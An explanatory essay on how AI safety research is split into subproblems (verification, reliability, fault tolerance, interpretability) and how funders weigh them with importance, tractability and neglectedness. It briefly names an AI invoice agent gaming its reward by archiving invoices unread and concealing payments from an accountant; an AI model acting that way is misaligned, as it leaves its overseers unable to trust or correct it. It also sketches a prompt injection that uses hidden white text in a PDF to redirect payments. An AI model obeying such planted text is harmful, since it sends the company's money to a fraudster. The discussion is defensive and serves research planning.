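# How AI safety research divides its effort among verification, reliability, fault tolerance and other foundational subproblems

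## What the subproblems are and how the field has been divided

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something nobody wanted. The work ranges from examining the internals of trained neural networks to see how they reach their answers, to proving theorems about the software around them. Researchers divide the field into subproblems, technical questions that people can study and fund separately, which requires deciding how much effort and money each one gets.

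A foundation with $10 million to spend this year might have to choose between two good proposals that could each use all of it. One is for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model and why it produces the outputs it does. The other is for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its requirements. To choose, the foundation would want to know how much each matters, how far more money would advance it, and how much others already spend on it. Measuring what others spend requires dividing the field into categories, and AI safety researchers have never agreed on these. Between 2014 and 2025 they published at least six lists of what the field consists of, and the same piece of work can be a main heading in one list and absent from another.

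### The terms, on one example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent is a program built around a language model, and it can take actions as well as write text. It reads the invoices suppliers email, compares each with the company's purchase orders, and asks the bank to pay. A small conventional program, the payment gate, sits between the agent and the bank and blocks any payment that breaks the company's rules.

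A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. Here, it might allow the agent to pay an invoice only if an approved purchase order matches its supplier and amount, only once, and only to the bank account on file for that supplier. *Validation* means checking that the specification captures what people want. This one would fail because it doesn't require the goods to have arrived, so the agent could follow it exactly and still pay for an order that was never shipped.

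*Verification* means checking that the system meets its specification, whether or not the specification is a good one. The company could run the agent on ten thousand old invoices and compare the results with the rules, but this would test only the cases somebody thought to include. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every case the specification describes. This is reasonable to attempt for the payment gate, because the rule is short and the gate is ordinary code. An engineer might prove that no sequence of requests can make the bank pay one invoice twice. For the language model, it is hard even to define what reading an invoice correctly means in terms a proof could use.

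A proof that the gate's design is sound doesn't show that the running program follows the design. Suppose the design has the gate look up an invoice in a ledger, pay it if there is no entry, and then record the payment. If a programmer lets two copies of the gate run at the same time, both may check the ledger before either records a payment, and the supplier gets paid twice. A *verified implementation* is software or hardware that has been proved to carry out its design correctly.

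*Reliability* is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated period and range of conditions. If the agent handles 99.9 percent of ordinary invoices correctly and 2,000 arrive each month, it will mishandle an average of two a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month with no errors is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5 percent. The definition has to include the period because the same agent is much less likely to get through a month without an error than to handle a single invoice correctly.

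*Robustness* is continued correct behaviour when inputs are unusual or chosen by an adversary. For example, a fraudster might send an agent that processes invoices a PDF with a false notice that the supplier has changed banks, written in white text on a white background so that a person can't see it. An agent with an excellent monthly record on ordinary invoices could fall for this every time.

*Fault tolerance* is the ability of a whole system to stay safe when some of its parts fail. Suppose the white text works, and the agent asks to send $40,000 to the fraudster. The gate compares the account number with the one on file and blocks the payment because they differ, so the company loses nothing even though the agent failed. If the fraudster had first altered the file, the agent and the gate would have failed together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

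### Six ways of cutting the field

AI safety researchers have not always used these words in these senses. The confusion goes back to one of the earliest lists of subproblems, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It divided the problem of building a safe smarter-than-human machine into highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant agent designs, and value specification. The first two differ from what engineers call reliability and fault tolerance. By a highly reliable design, Soares and Fallenstein meant one that reasons well and behaves as intended even in situations its programmers never envisioned. They proposed mathematical research (on how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent, for instance) to explain why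 a design should work, whereas an engineer would want a failure rate.

Error tolerance meant tolerance of the programmers' own errors. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that would let people correct it or shut it down after they had given it the wrong goal. In the institute's later agenda on machine learning, Taylor (2016) explains the term as avoiding large side effects and bad incentives even when the objective is imperfect. In the invoice case, the term describes an agent that does not conceal payments from the accountant who wants to correct it, not a gate that catches a bad payment.

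Soares and Fallenstein limited MIRI's list to problems that were tractable, uncrowded, useful for aligned systems in particular, and unsafe to hand over to future machines. They considered program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left it out mainly because a "vibrant community" was already studying it. The agenda does include one special form of verification, which is how a self-improving agent could check the successor it is about to build. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot rule out its own inconsistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof has trouble verifying a successor that reasons the same way.

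The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports research on AI risk, listed verification first when it divided up the field. Its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sorts the computer science into verification, validity, security and control. The paper first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015 and accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Verification concerns the question "Did I build the system right?", and validity concerns "Did I build the right system?" Security means keeping unauthorised parties from manipulating the system, and control concerns whether people can still fix a system that they built wrong.

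The distinction between verification and validity is important in their scheme. A verification theorem for an agent, they write, has the form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An agent with a flawless proof can still do harm in two ways. First, the assumptions may be false. For the payment gate, φ might include the claim that a manager approved every order in the database, but somebody may have added an order without approval. Second, the requirement itself may be wrong. Their robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt again. Further proof doesn't help with a bad requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to prove ψ against.

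Russell and colleagues also put verified implementation under verification. Their example was seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program on which all the others run) that its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. They gave reliability and fault tolerance no heading. They mention fault isolation briefly under security, as something that could be built on a secure hardware platform. Their section on control concerns people's ability to intervene, rather than components that take over when others fail.

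Then a group from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI drew up a list closer to everyday machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, started from accidents and sorted five research problems by where the trouble begins. Their running example, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises, was a household cleaning robot that must not try out a quicker way of mopping by putting the mop into an electrical outlet. The same five problems fit the invoice agent:

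- Avoiding side effects: the agent deletes a supplier's record to clear a mismatch.
- Avoiding reward hacking: its developers reward it for an empty inbox, and it archives the invoices unread.
- Scalable supervision: the accountant has time to check 20 payments out of 2,000.
- Safe exploration: while learning how the bank's system works, the agent tries a real transfer.
- Distributional shift: the company opens a branch abroad, and the invoices no longer look like those in the training data.

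The last of these is a large part of robustness. Verification, reliability and fault tolerance are not among the five, probably because the list is organised by the causes of accidents and has no obvious place for safeguards that work regardless of the cause. The gate that compares account numbers, for example, does the same job whether the agent was fooled, badly trained or given the wrong objective.

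In January 2017 Richard Mallah tried to combine the existing lists in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, which has chapters on foundations, verification, validation, security and control. Merging the lists split some subproblems across chapters. Verified components are under verification, verified "downstack" software (the layers beneath the AI system) is under security, and MIRI's error-tolerant design is under validation. The verification chapter runs from page 11 to page 13 and the validation chapter from page 14 to page 33. This difference doesn't measure research effort, because validation had by then come to include almost everything from reward hacking to distributional shift.

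John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, also co-wrote the next list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). *Unsolved Problems* names four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering models towards human values that are hard to specify) and systemic safety (dealing with hazards around the model, such as cyberattacks). It also rates its problems for importance and neglectedness. It mentions verification only in a remark about certificates that a model resists attack. It treats reliability as a property of organisations, such as those that run nuclear power plants and air traffic control with few catastrophes. Part of fault tolerance appears under monitoring, where a detector that identifies malicious use could switch the system to a fail-safe policy.

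Hendrycks and colleagues distanced their work from older engineering because they expected the safety methods of conventional software not to carry over to neural networks. The weights learned in training determine a network's behavior, and they lack the modular structure that lets an engineer trace a bug to its source. Russell and colleagues had hoped for systems made of distinct components, in which guarantees about the parts would combine into guarantees about the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 argument seems right about the language model in the invoice example, but it applies much less to the gate, the ledger and the operating system underneath, which are conventional software.

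*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (May 2025) gave verification its own section again. More than 100 people from 11 countries had met in Singapore the month before to discuss a draft from a committee that included Russell and Tegmark. The report covers risk assessment, development and control, and divides development into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification. The question attached to verification is unchanged from 2015, but the definition has widened to "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. The wider definition includes attempts to break a system with hostile inputs, experiments on models in which researchers have planted flaws, and interpretability. The foundation's two proposals now fall under the same heading.

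Formal verification is a special case within that heading. The document says it gives a 100 percent guarantee under the stated assumptions, but that present methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. Building systems from small verified components, starting with the hardware, falls under design and implementation instead. The word "Reliable" appears in the subtitle, "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem", and in the title of the chapter on development, but the glossary has no entry for reliability. Fault tolerance is not listed as its own item. Checking whether a critical system keeps working when a component fails counts as risk assessment, while isolating a compromised component without stopping critical functions counts as incident response. The idea behind fault tolerance also shapes the whole document, which follows a "defence-in-depth"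 model in which several layers of safeguards back each other up.

### What a missing category does to a count

| List | Verification | Reliability | Fault tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Omitted as crowded | Word used in another sense | "Error tolerance" in another sense |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Main heading | No heading | Passing mention under security |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Not among the five | Not among the five | Not among the five |
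| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Main heading, partly under security | No heading | No heading |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Remark under robustness | Trait of organisations | Fragment under monitoring |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | Section, shared with interpretability | In titles, but not in the glossary | Split between assessment and control |

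Any count of papers, researchers or grants depends on the categories used to sort them. If the categories are the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), a paper on fault tolerance goes under the most similar problem or under "other". The count then can't be used to tell whether fault tolerance is neglected, and the same is true of any other subproblem without its own category.

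Merging topics, by contrast, hides how little work the smallest one receives. Suppose that of 200 papers, 60 are on interpretability, 36 on hostile inputs and 4 on formal verification. Counted separately, formal verification makes up 2 percent of the total. The 2025 heading combines all three topics into a group of 100 papers, half the total, and the foundation would conclude that verification needs its money least.

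A topic's absence from a research agenda is poor evidence that it is neglected. The 2014 agenda omits verification because so many people were already working on it. Most of them were presumably outside AI safety, so a count of AI safety papers would miss their work. Whether their proofs about kernels and compilers should count as effort on the safety of an AI agent depends on how much of that work carries over, which can't be determined by counting papers.

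## How a priority score is calculated and turned into a split of effort

Suppose the foundation with $10 million has settled on its categories and knows roughly how much effort each one already gets. It still needs to know how much good an extra dollar would do in formal verification and in interpretability. Nobody can observe this directly, so people who compare causes usually break it into three quantities that they hope are easier to estimate, then multiply them.

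### The three-factor formula

The quantities are importance (the good that would follow from solving the subproblem), tractability (how much of it a given proportional increase in effort would solve) and neglectedness (how large a proportional increase an extra dollar makes). As ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort
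- neglectedness = proportional increase in effort ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying them cancels the share solved and the proportional increase, which leaves good done ÷ extra dollars.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving formal verification completely would do 1,000 units of good, so each percentage point is worth 10. The field spends $20 million a year on it, and a 1 percent increase in effort would solve another 0.05 percentage points of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 5 percent increase, which would solve 0.25 points and do 2.5 units of good. If interpretability had the same importance and tractability but the field spent $200 million a year on it, the same $1 million would be only a 0.5 percent increase and would do 0.25 units of good.

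*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The framework began as an informal checklist. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later arrived at nearly the same thing in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), which asks when it is worth funding research on a problem if nobody knows how hard it is. Under his assumptions, an extra dollar is worth kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the money spent so far, and k reflects how readily further money produces a solution. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He hadn't set out to reproduce the checklist, and he took the match as some evidence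 that it was sound.

In a later talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) gave the general version in calculus. If V is value, S is progress towards a solution and W is the work done so far, then

dV/dW = [dV ÷ (dS/S)] × [(dS/S) ÷ (dW/W)] × [1/W].

The middle term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that goes with a 1 percent change in another.

To avoid multiplying very large and very small numbers, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. A problem that attracts $10 million a year gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with $100 million gets 6. A problem gets 6 points for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 10 percent of it, and 4 if doubling would solve 1 percent. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by four points, a factor of 100, and treats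 a gap of three or less as a close call. The margin needs to be wide because each score is a rough guess and the errors add up.

### What critics object to

Because the middle terms cancel, the formula is true by definition and can't be evidence that neglected problems are better. It helps only if the three factors are easier to estimate than the answer. Critics doubt this, especially for tractability. Somebody who can estimate what share of formal verification a 10 percent increase in funding would solve has probably already worked out what the money would buy, and could divide that benefit by the cost. *Evaluation Frameworks* similarly describes the three factors as a proxy for the true marginal impact of a donation. Cotton-Barratt grants that the factorisation is mathematically trivial but defends it as easier to interpret and measure. That seems right for neglectedness, which people can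 at least try to count, but less obviously right for the other two factors.

It's also easy to count neglectedness twice. A researcher asked how tractable interpretability is may think about what another $1 million would achieve. Her answer would already reflect that many people work on it and have taken the easy problems, so multiplying it by neglectedness would penalise the field twice for being crowded. The question has to be about a proportional increase, such as what 10 percent more effort would solve, but most people don't naturally think about tractability that way.

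The formula also fails when nobody works on a problem, because any increase from zero is an infinite percentage increase. In practice, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Scores also depend heavily on how people draw the boundaries of each problem. A narrow problem chosen because it is promising will usually score higher than a broad one, as in 80,000 Hours' example of malaria and global health. Someone who wanted formal verification to score well could compare "proofs for software that guards AI agents" with the whole of interpretability. A less obvious mistake is to measure importance and neglectedness over different boundaries. If the foundation credits formal verification with the benefits of all verified software, but counts only what AI safety groups spend on it, the subproblem will look more important and more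 neglected than it is.

Engineers outside AI safety also formally verify kernels and compilers. 80,000 Hours would usually leave their work out of the neglectedness score and account for it under tractability. If outsiders already make most of the progress, doubling the small effort inside AI safety will solve little, so the tractability score should be low. An analyst could instead count outside work, discounted for relevance. Either method should give roughly the same answer if the analyst applies it to both factors, but an analyst who ignores outside work in both will overrate formal verification.

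### Logarithmic returns and the best split

The formula gives the value of the next dollar spent on a subproblem, but the foundation has ten million dollars to divide. Each dollar it gives to a subproblem makes that subproblem less neglected, so the foundation also needs to know how quickly the value of further effort falls.

The usual assumption is that each doubling of effort in an area does the same amount of good. If an area receives effort R, the value of that effort is then w·ln(R), where ln is the natural logarithm and w is the area's weight. The value of a little more effort is the slope of this curve, w/R. In the three-factor formula, w is importance times tractability, and 1/R is neglectedness.

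Suppose formal verification has w = 0.2 and gets 5 units of effort, while interpretability has w = 0.4 and gets 60. These numbers are invented, and the units could be researchers or millions of dollars.

| Invented example | Formal verification | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, w | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Effort now, R | 5 | 60 |
| Value of the next unit, w/R | 0.04 | about 0.0067 |
| Best share of the 65 units | about 21.7 | about 43.3 |

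The next unit does six times as much good in verification as in interpretability, even though interpretability has twice the weight. The last row follows because moving a unit from an area with a lower w/R to one with a higher w/R raises the total. The moves stop helping only when w/R is the same everywhere, which means that R is proportional to w. Each area's best share of the budget is therefore its w divided by the sum of all the w's, which here is one third for verification and two thirds for interpretability.

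So verification should get the next dollar, although interpretability should get twice as much money in total. Cotton-Barratt calls the first marginal priority and the second absolute priority. People who confuse the two can argue about whether verification is the top priority without disagreeing, because here it is the top priority for the next grant but not for the field as a whole.

The foundation can add its own units but can't move the 60 that others have put into interpretability. If it has 10 units, putting them all into verification adds 0.2·ln(15/5), or about 0.22, while interpretability would add 0.4·ln(70/60), or about 0.06. Verification's advantage averages about three and a half times over those 10 units, down from six times for the first unit. It would disappear when verification reached 30 units, because 0.2/30 equals 0.4/60.

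All of this assumes that other funders don't react. They might see the foundation's grants as a sign that verification is worthwhile and add money, or they might decide that verification no longer needs their money and withdraw it. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption in his model and says it could be wrong in either direction. Some of the work might also happen without the foundation's grants, in which case the grants add less than they appear to.

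The result is sensitive to the weights. The present split of 5 to 60 would be ideal if interpretability's weight were 12 times verification's instead of twice. That sixfold difference is only about 1.6 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, well within the range that counts as a close call. If the foundation has overrated verification by a factor of 2.5 and underrated interpretability by the same factor, the ranking reverses. Errors of that size are not surprising when guessing the value of unfinished research.

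### Problems of unknown difficulty

The case for logarithmic returns comes from ignorance about how hard research problems are. Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that people solve completely once their total effort reaches some amount D, and not at all before then. They don't know D, even to the nearest factor of ten. He suggests spreading the probability for D evenly over a logarithmic scale, from its lowest plausible value x to its highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

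Suppose solving a problem could cost anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion. If each of the four factors of ten in that range has a 25 percent chance of containing the true cost, each doubling of total spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds as much to that chance as going from $1 million to $2 million, but costs a thousand times as much.

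This also limits how much tractability can vary. Once people have spent z without success, Cotton-Barratt estimates tractability as p ÷ ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. If y is ten times z, the logarithm is 2.3, and if y is ten thousand times z, it is 9.2. A thousandfold error in y therefore changes the estimate only fourfold if p stays the same. For a quick estimate of benefit per dollar, he divides the expected yearly benefit by the yearly spending and by this logarithm. For nuclear fusion, he supposes a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, which gives about $22 of benefit per dollar.

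*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses this point to challenge anyone who dismisses a cause as hopelessly hard. It argues that someone who thinks one cause is 100 times more tractable than another must believe that the first is unusually tractable, that returns depart strongly from the logarithmic pattern, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the second.

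Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields often show the same pattern as single problems. Suppose a field contains many problems whose difficulties range over several factors of ten, and the harder ones are no more valuable than the easier ones. If researchers solve the easy ones first, each new batch of similar value will take about ten times the effort of the last. He warns that this pattern is only approximate and can break down near the beginning or end of a field. In one of his simulations, researchers work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5 percent harder than the last. When total effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of further work falls by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

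A logarithm is a poor fit where people know roughly how much effort a job will take. Cotton-Barratt separates problems of unknown difficulty from engineering, where people repeat a known task and can predict the effort. Formal verification includes both. An experienced team could probably estimate how long a proof about the payment gate would take, but nobody could do that for a proof about the language model. Using one curve for both would understate how dependable the predictable work is, and might overstate the prospects of the work whose difficulty is unknown.

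### When neglect is a bad sign

Logarithmic returns imply that effort is most valuable where there is least of it. This doesn't hold at very low levels of effort, because many projects need a minimum size before they produce anything.

Suppose formal verification of AI systems has no value until a shared library of proofs exists, and the library takes 12 units of effort. If 5 units are already in place, a sixth adds nothing, so a small donor would do more good by giving to interpretability. A donor with 7 units could finish the library. If the earlier curve applies from that point on, those 7 units yield 0.2·ln(12), or about 0.5, compared with about 0.04 if they went to interpretability. Because verification is so neglected, the value of a grant depends on whether it is large enough to complete the library. This threshold may also explain why the area stays neglected, since no small donor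 wants to go first.

80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns like these are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas, and isn't sure that they occur in problem areas even at very small scales. One reason for doubt is that the first work on an untouched problem produces useful information, since it might show that the problem is easier than anyone thought. This is a fair argument for a small exploratory grant, but a weak one for several grants that are each too small to fund a working team.

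A bigger worry is that people may have left an area alone because they know it is hopeless. Perpetual motion machines are the standard example. They would be extremely useful and almost nobody works on them, but the chance of success is close to zero. Ageing is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of global ill health to it and finds only a handful of institutes trying to prevent its causes. Many scientists stay away because they expect to fail, and 80,000 Hours counts this as a major reason not to work on ageing now, though it leaves open whether the scale of the problem makes up for it.

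Low effort is therefore evidence about w as well as a measure of R. If competent researchers have considered formal verification for neural networks and chosen to work on other problems, the foundation should lower its estimate of w. In the invented example, cutting verification's weight from 0.2 to about 0.033 removes its whole advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes limits in current proof methods that make this a real possibility.

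People also neglect things for bad reasons. They may not care about those who would benefit, as 80,000 Hours believes is true of future generations. The work may also fall between two academic disciplines, so that neither rewards it. This is plausibly a problem for formal verification of AI systems, which needs people who understand both mathematical proof and machine learning. Asking researchers who considered a subproblem why they didn't pursue it can help show whether the reasons were bad. A low headcount is encouraging if they thought the work wouldn't get them a job, but not if they couldn't see how to start, which suggests that the subproblem is hard to make progress on.

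A problem that looks crowded can also have more room for useful work than it seems. Two groups that spend millions opposing each other make a problem look crowded without solving any of it, because their spending still counts as effort. In a field of 1,000 people, nearly all may use the same method and leave a good alternative untouched. Returns also probably fall more slowly in large problems, because these start with more easy pieces.

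A particular researcher can't decide what to work on from these calculations alone. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median performer. An outstanding interpretability researcher who would be mediocre at formal proof should therefore ignore a sixfold difference between the areas' scores. The foundation should do the same if the only verification team it can find is weak.

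### When the work gets done

A unit of effort can also be worth more in one year than in another. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, notes that people see distant problems poorly. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. They could have chosen better by waiting. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

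Other kinds of work are better done early. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, lists training, efforts to change a field's direction, and anything that brings in more people or money, since the benefits have longer to accumulate. Research with many steps that must be done in order also needs an early start. Verification is one example, because engineers can't prove that a system meets its specification until someone has written it. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, and the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

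He later added a reason for early research that Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If dangerous AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each of them will have mattered more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) quantified this by comparing safety work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that. The median estimates from a few of his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the late one, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much effort in total. Multiplying these favours work on the early problem by a factor of 3.3.

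He then tried the opposite assumption about growth, under which work today attracts a proportional amount of work later. The comparison then depends on how much work people had already done on each problem, and the median estimate was three times as much on the late problem. That gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours work on the late problem by about 50%. The individual estimates varied enough to reverse either answer. The safest conclusion is his own observation that neither kind of work was better by several factors of ten.

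The estimates are now more than a decade old, and expected AI timelines have shortened a great deal since. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of its value. In the invented example, that would cut verification's 0.04 to 0.032, still nearly five times interpretability's figure even if interpretability produced results immediately. Somebody who expects such AI within two years, however, would reasonably give a long research programme almost nothing.

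Ord also expects AI safety to be more neglected now than later, which raises the value of direct work today. He told Wiblin (2026) that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but that he would rather have different people specialise in different time horizons than have everyone focus on the same one. A funder could try to calculate the mix with a model like the one in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, where one funder controls all the money and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. The foundation controls only a small part of the money, so it would also have to guess what everyone else will do.

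### When the parts depend on each other

So far the foundation could value each subproblem separately and add up the results, but some subproblems are useful only in combination. For example, the payment gate protects the company only if its specification, verification and implementation are all sound.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the specification and the verification of the design each have a 0.9 chance of being right, and the implementation has a 0.2 chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that everything works is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Adding 0.05 to the implementation's chance raises this to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.2025, a gain of 0.0405. Adding 0.05 to the specification's chance instead raises it only to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.171, a gain of 0.009. The first gain is 4.5 times the second, which is also the ratio of the specification's original chance to the implementation's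 (0.9 / 0.2).

Even if the company perfected both the specification and the verification, its chance of success would be only 0.2, slightly lower than the small improvement to the implementation would give it. However much a field refines its strong parts, its weak part still limits its chance of success, and measuring each part separately won't show this limit.

However, the comparison assumes that adding 0.05 costs the same for every part. Suppose $1 million would add 0.05 to the specification's chance but only 0.01 to the implementation's. Spending it on specification would raise the total to 0.171, slightly more than the 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.1701 from spending it on implementation, the weakest part. In this example, implementation is the better choice as long as a given improvement costs less than 4.5 times as much there as in a strong part.

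So the foundation has to find out why the part is weak. If hardly anyone has worked on verified implementation, there may be easy improvements left, and the low chance and the lack of past work both favour funding it. If good teams have worked on it for years and the chance is still 0.2, it may be the hardest part to improve. Cotton-Barratt similarly notes that when people break a research question into smaller ones, nearly all the difficulty may lie in one of them, so progress on the others helps very little. The foundation would then have to choose between easy work that achieves little by itself and essential work that may fail.

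The priority reverses when any one of several safeguards is enough. Suppose two independent safeguards have a 0.9 and a 0.2 chance of stopping a bad payment. Both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Adding 0.05 to the weaker one lowers this to 0.075, while adding 0.05 to the stronger one lowers it to 0.04. The company should therefore improve the stronger safeguard, unless the weaker one is much cheaper to improve. If a common-cause failure is possible, these failure probabilities are far too low.

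## What experts say when asked to rate the subproblems

Since the foundation can't observe importance or tractability, it could ask people who work in the field. Researchers have published several sets of ratings. The most detailed comes from a 2025 survey about what an extra $10 million, the sum the foundation has, would achieve in each area. Respondents ranked formal verification in the lower half, and the survey didn't cover fault tolerance by name. How much weight the foundation should give these results depends on who the respondents were and how they understood the questions.

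### Two early sets of scores

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published what he called "entirely subjective" scores for ten existing research areas. He rated each area out of ten on how much it would help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, how much a researcher would learn from it, and how neglected it was. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020, and forecast it for 2030.

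The forecast matters to a student choosing a field, because she will do most of her work years later. Critch gave interpretability 8 for helpfulness. He thought its neglect had fallen from 8 to 6 since 2015 and would fall to 2 by 2030. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they make decisions, got only 3 for helpfulness, but he expected it to stay neglected, with its score falling from 9 to 8 and then to 7 over the same period. He didn't score tractability, so readers can't use his table to work out the value of an extra dollar.

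None of his ten areas is formal verification, reliability or fault tolerance. The closest is robustness in situations unlike the training data, which got 1 for helpfulness and 5, 3 and 1 for neglect, partly because companies need robust products anyway. Yet his case for agent foundations includes an argument about reliability. If AI systems carry out some operation a million times, each one must have about a 99.99994 percent chance of being safe for people to be even 55 percent sure that none causes a disaster. Showing that a system meets such a standard is a separate research problem, which his table doesn't include.

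*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave twelve problems one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, got three dots for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. The paper rated it so important because a future AI system might learn an approximation of human values, and a second system might then try to score well on it. The second system could exploit errors in the approximation instead of doing what people want.

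Critch was scoring a different kind of robustness, but that doesn't fully explain the disagreement about importance. He worried most about interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and he wanted robustness research to pay more attention to them. Robustness is rated as fairly crowded in both sets of scores, but a crowded area can have neglected parts. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2021 that research on adversarial robustness largely assumed an attacker who could change an input only slightly. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to keep the changes small.

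The dots are too coarse to settle many priorities. Nine of the twelve problems have three dots for importance. In a companion post, Hendrycks and a co-author gave three dots for neglectedness both to making models avoid power, which "a handful of people" were studying, and to automating moral philosophy, which nobody was studying. They gave power avoidance two dots for tractability, partly because almost nobody had worked on it and plenty of easy problems remained. The neglectedness rating already reflects that lack of work, so multiplying the dots would count it twice. The tractability rating may still be right, but they were working on power avoidance themselves, which is a reason to want other people's ratings too.

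Hendrycks and Mazeika's table also has no row for formal verification, reliability or fault tolerance, which is odd because the same paper recommends redundancy, layered defences and fail-safes. They also measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99.99 percent is four nines. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant average rate, each extra nine makes the expected wait for one ten times longer. They conclude that the returns to reliability don't diminish steeply, though this leaves out the cost of each extra nine. They seem to regard reliability as a result of many kinds of safety work, which is reasonable, but a funder working from their table wouldn't think to fund it separately.

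### The 2025 survey

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from many more people. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the results in May 2025. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories. They invited 515 people, starting with researchers who had first-authored a paper chosen as an example of one of the areas, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know. This produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

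Respondents rated each area's importance and tractability by scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

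O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a score they called promise, with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, leaving 76 in the ranking. The table shows some of them, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
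| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | 13 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 15 |
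| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 | 45 |
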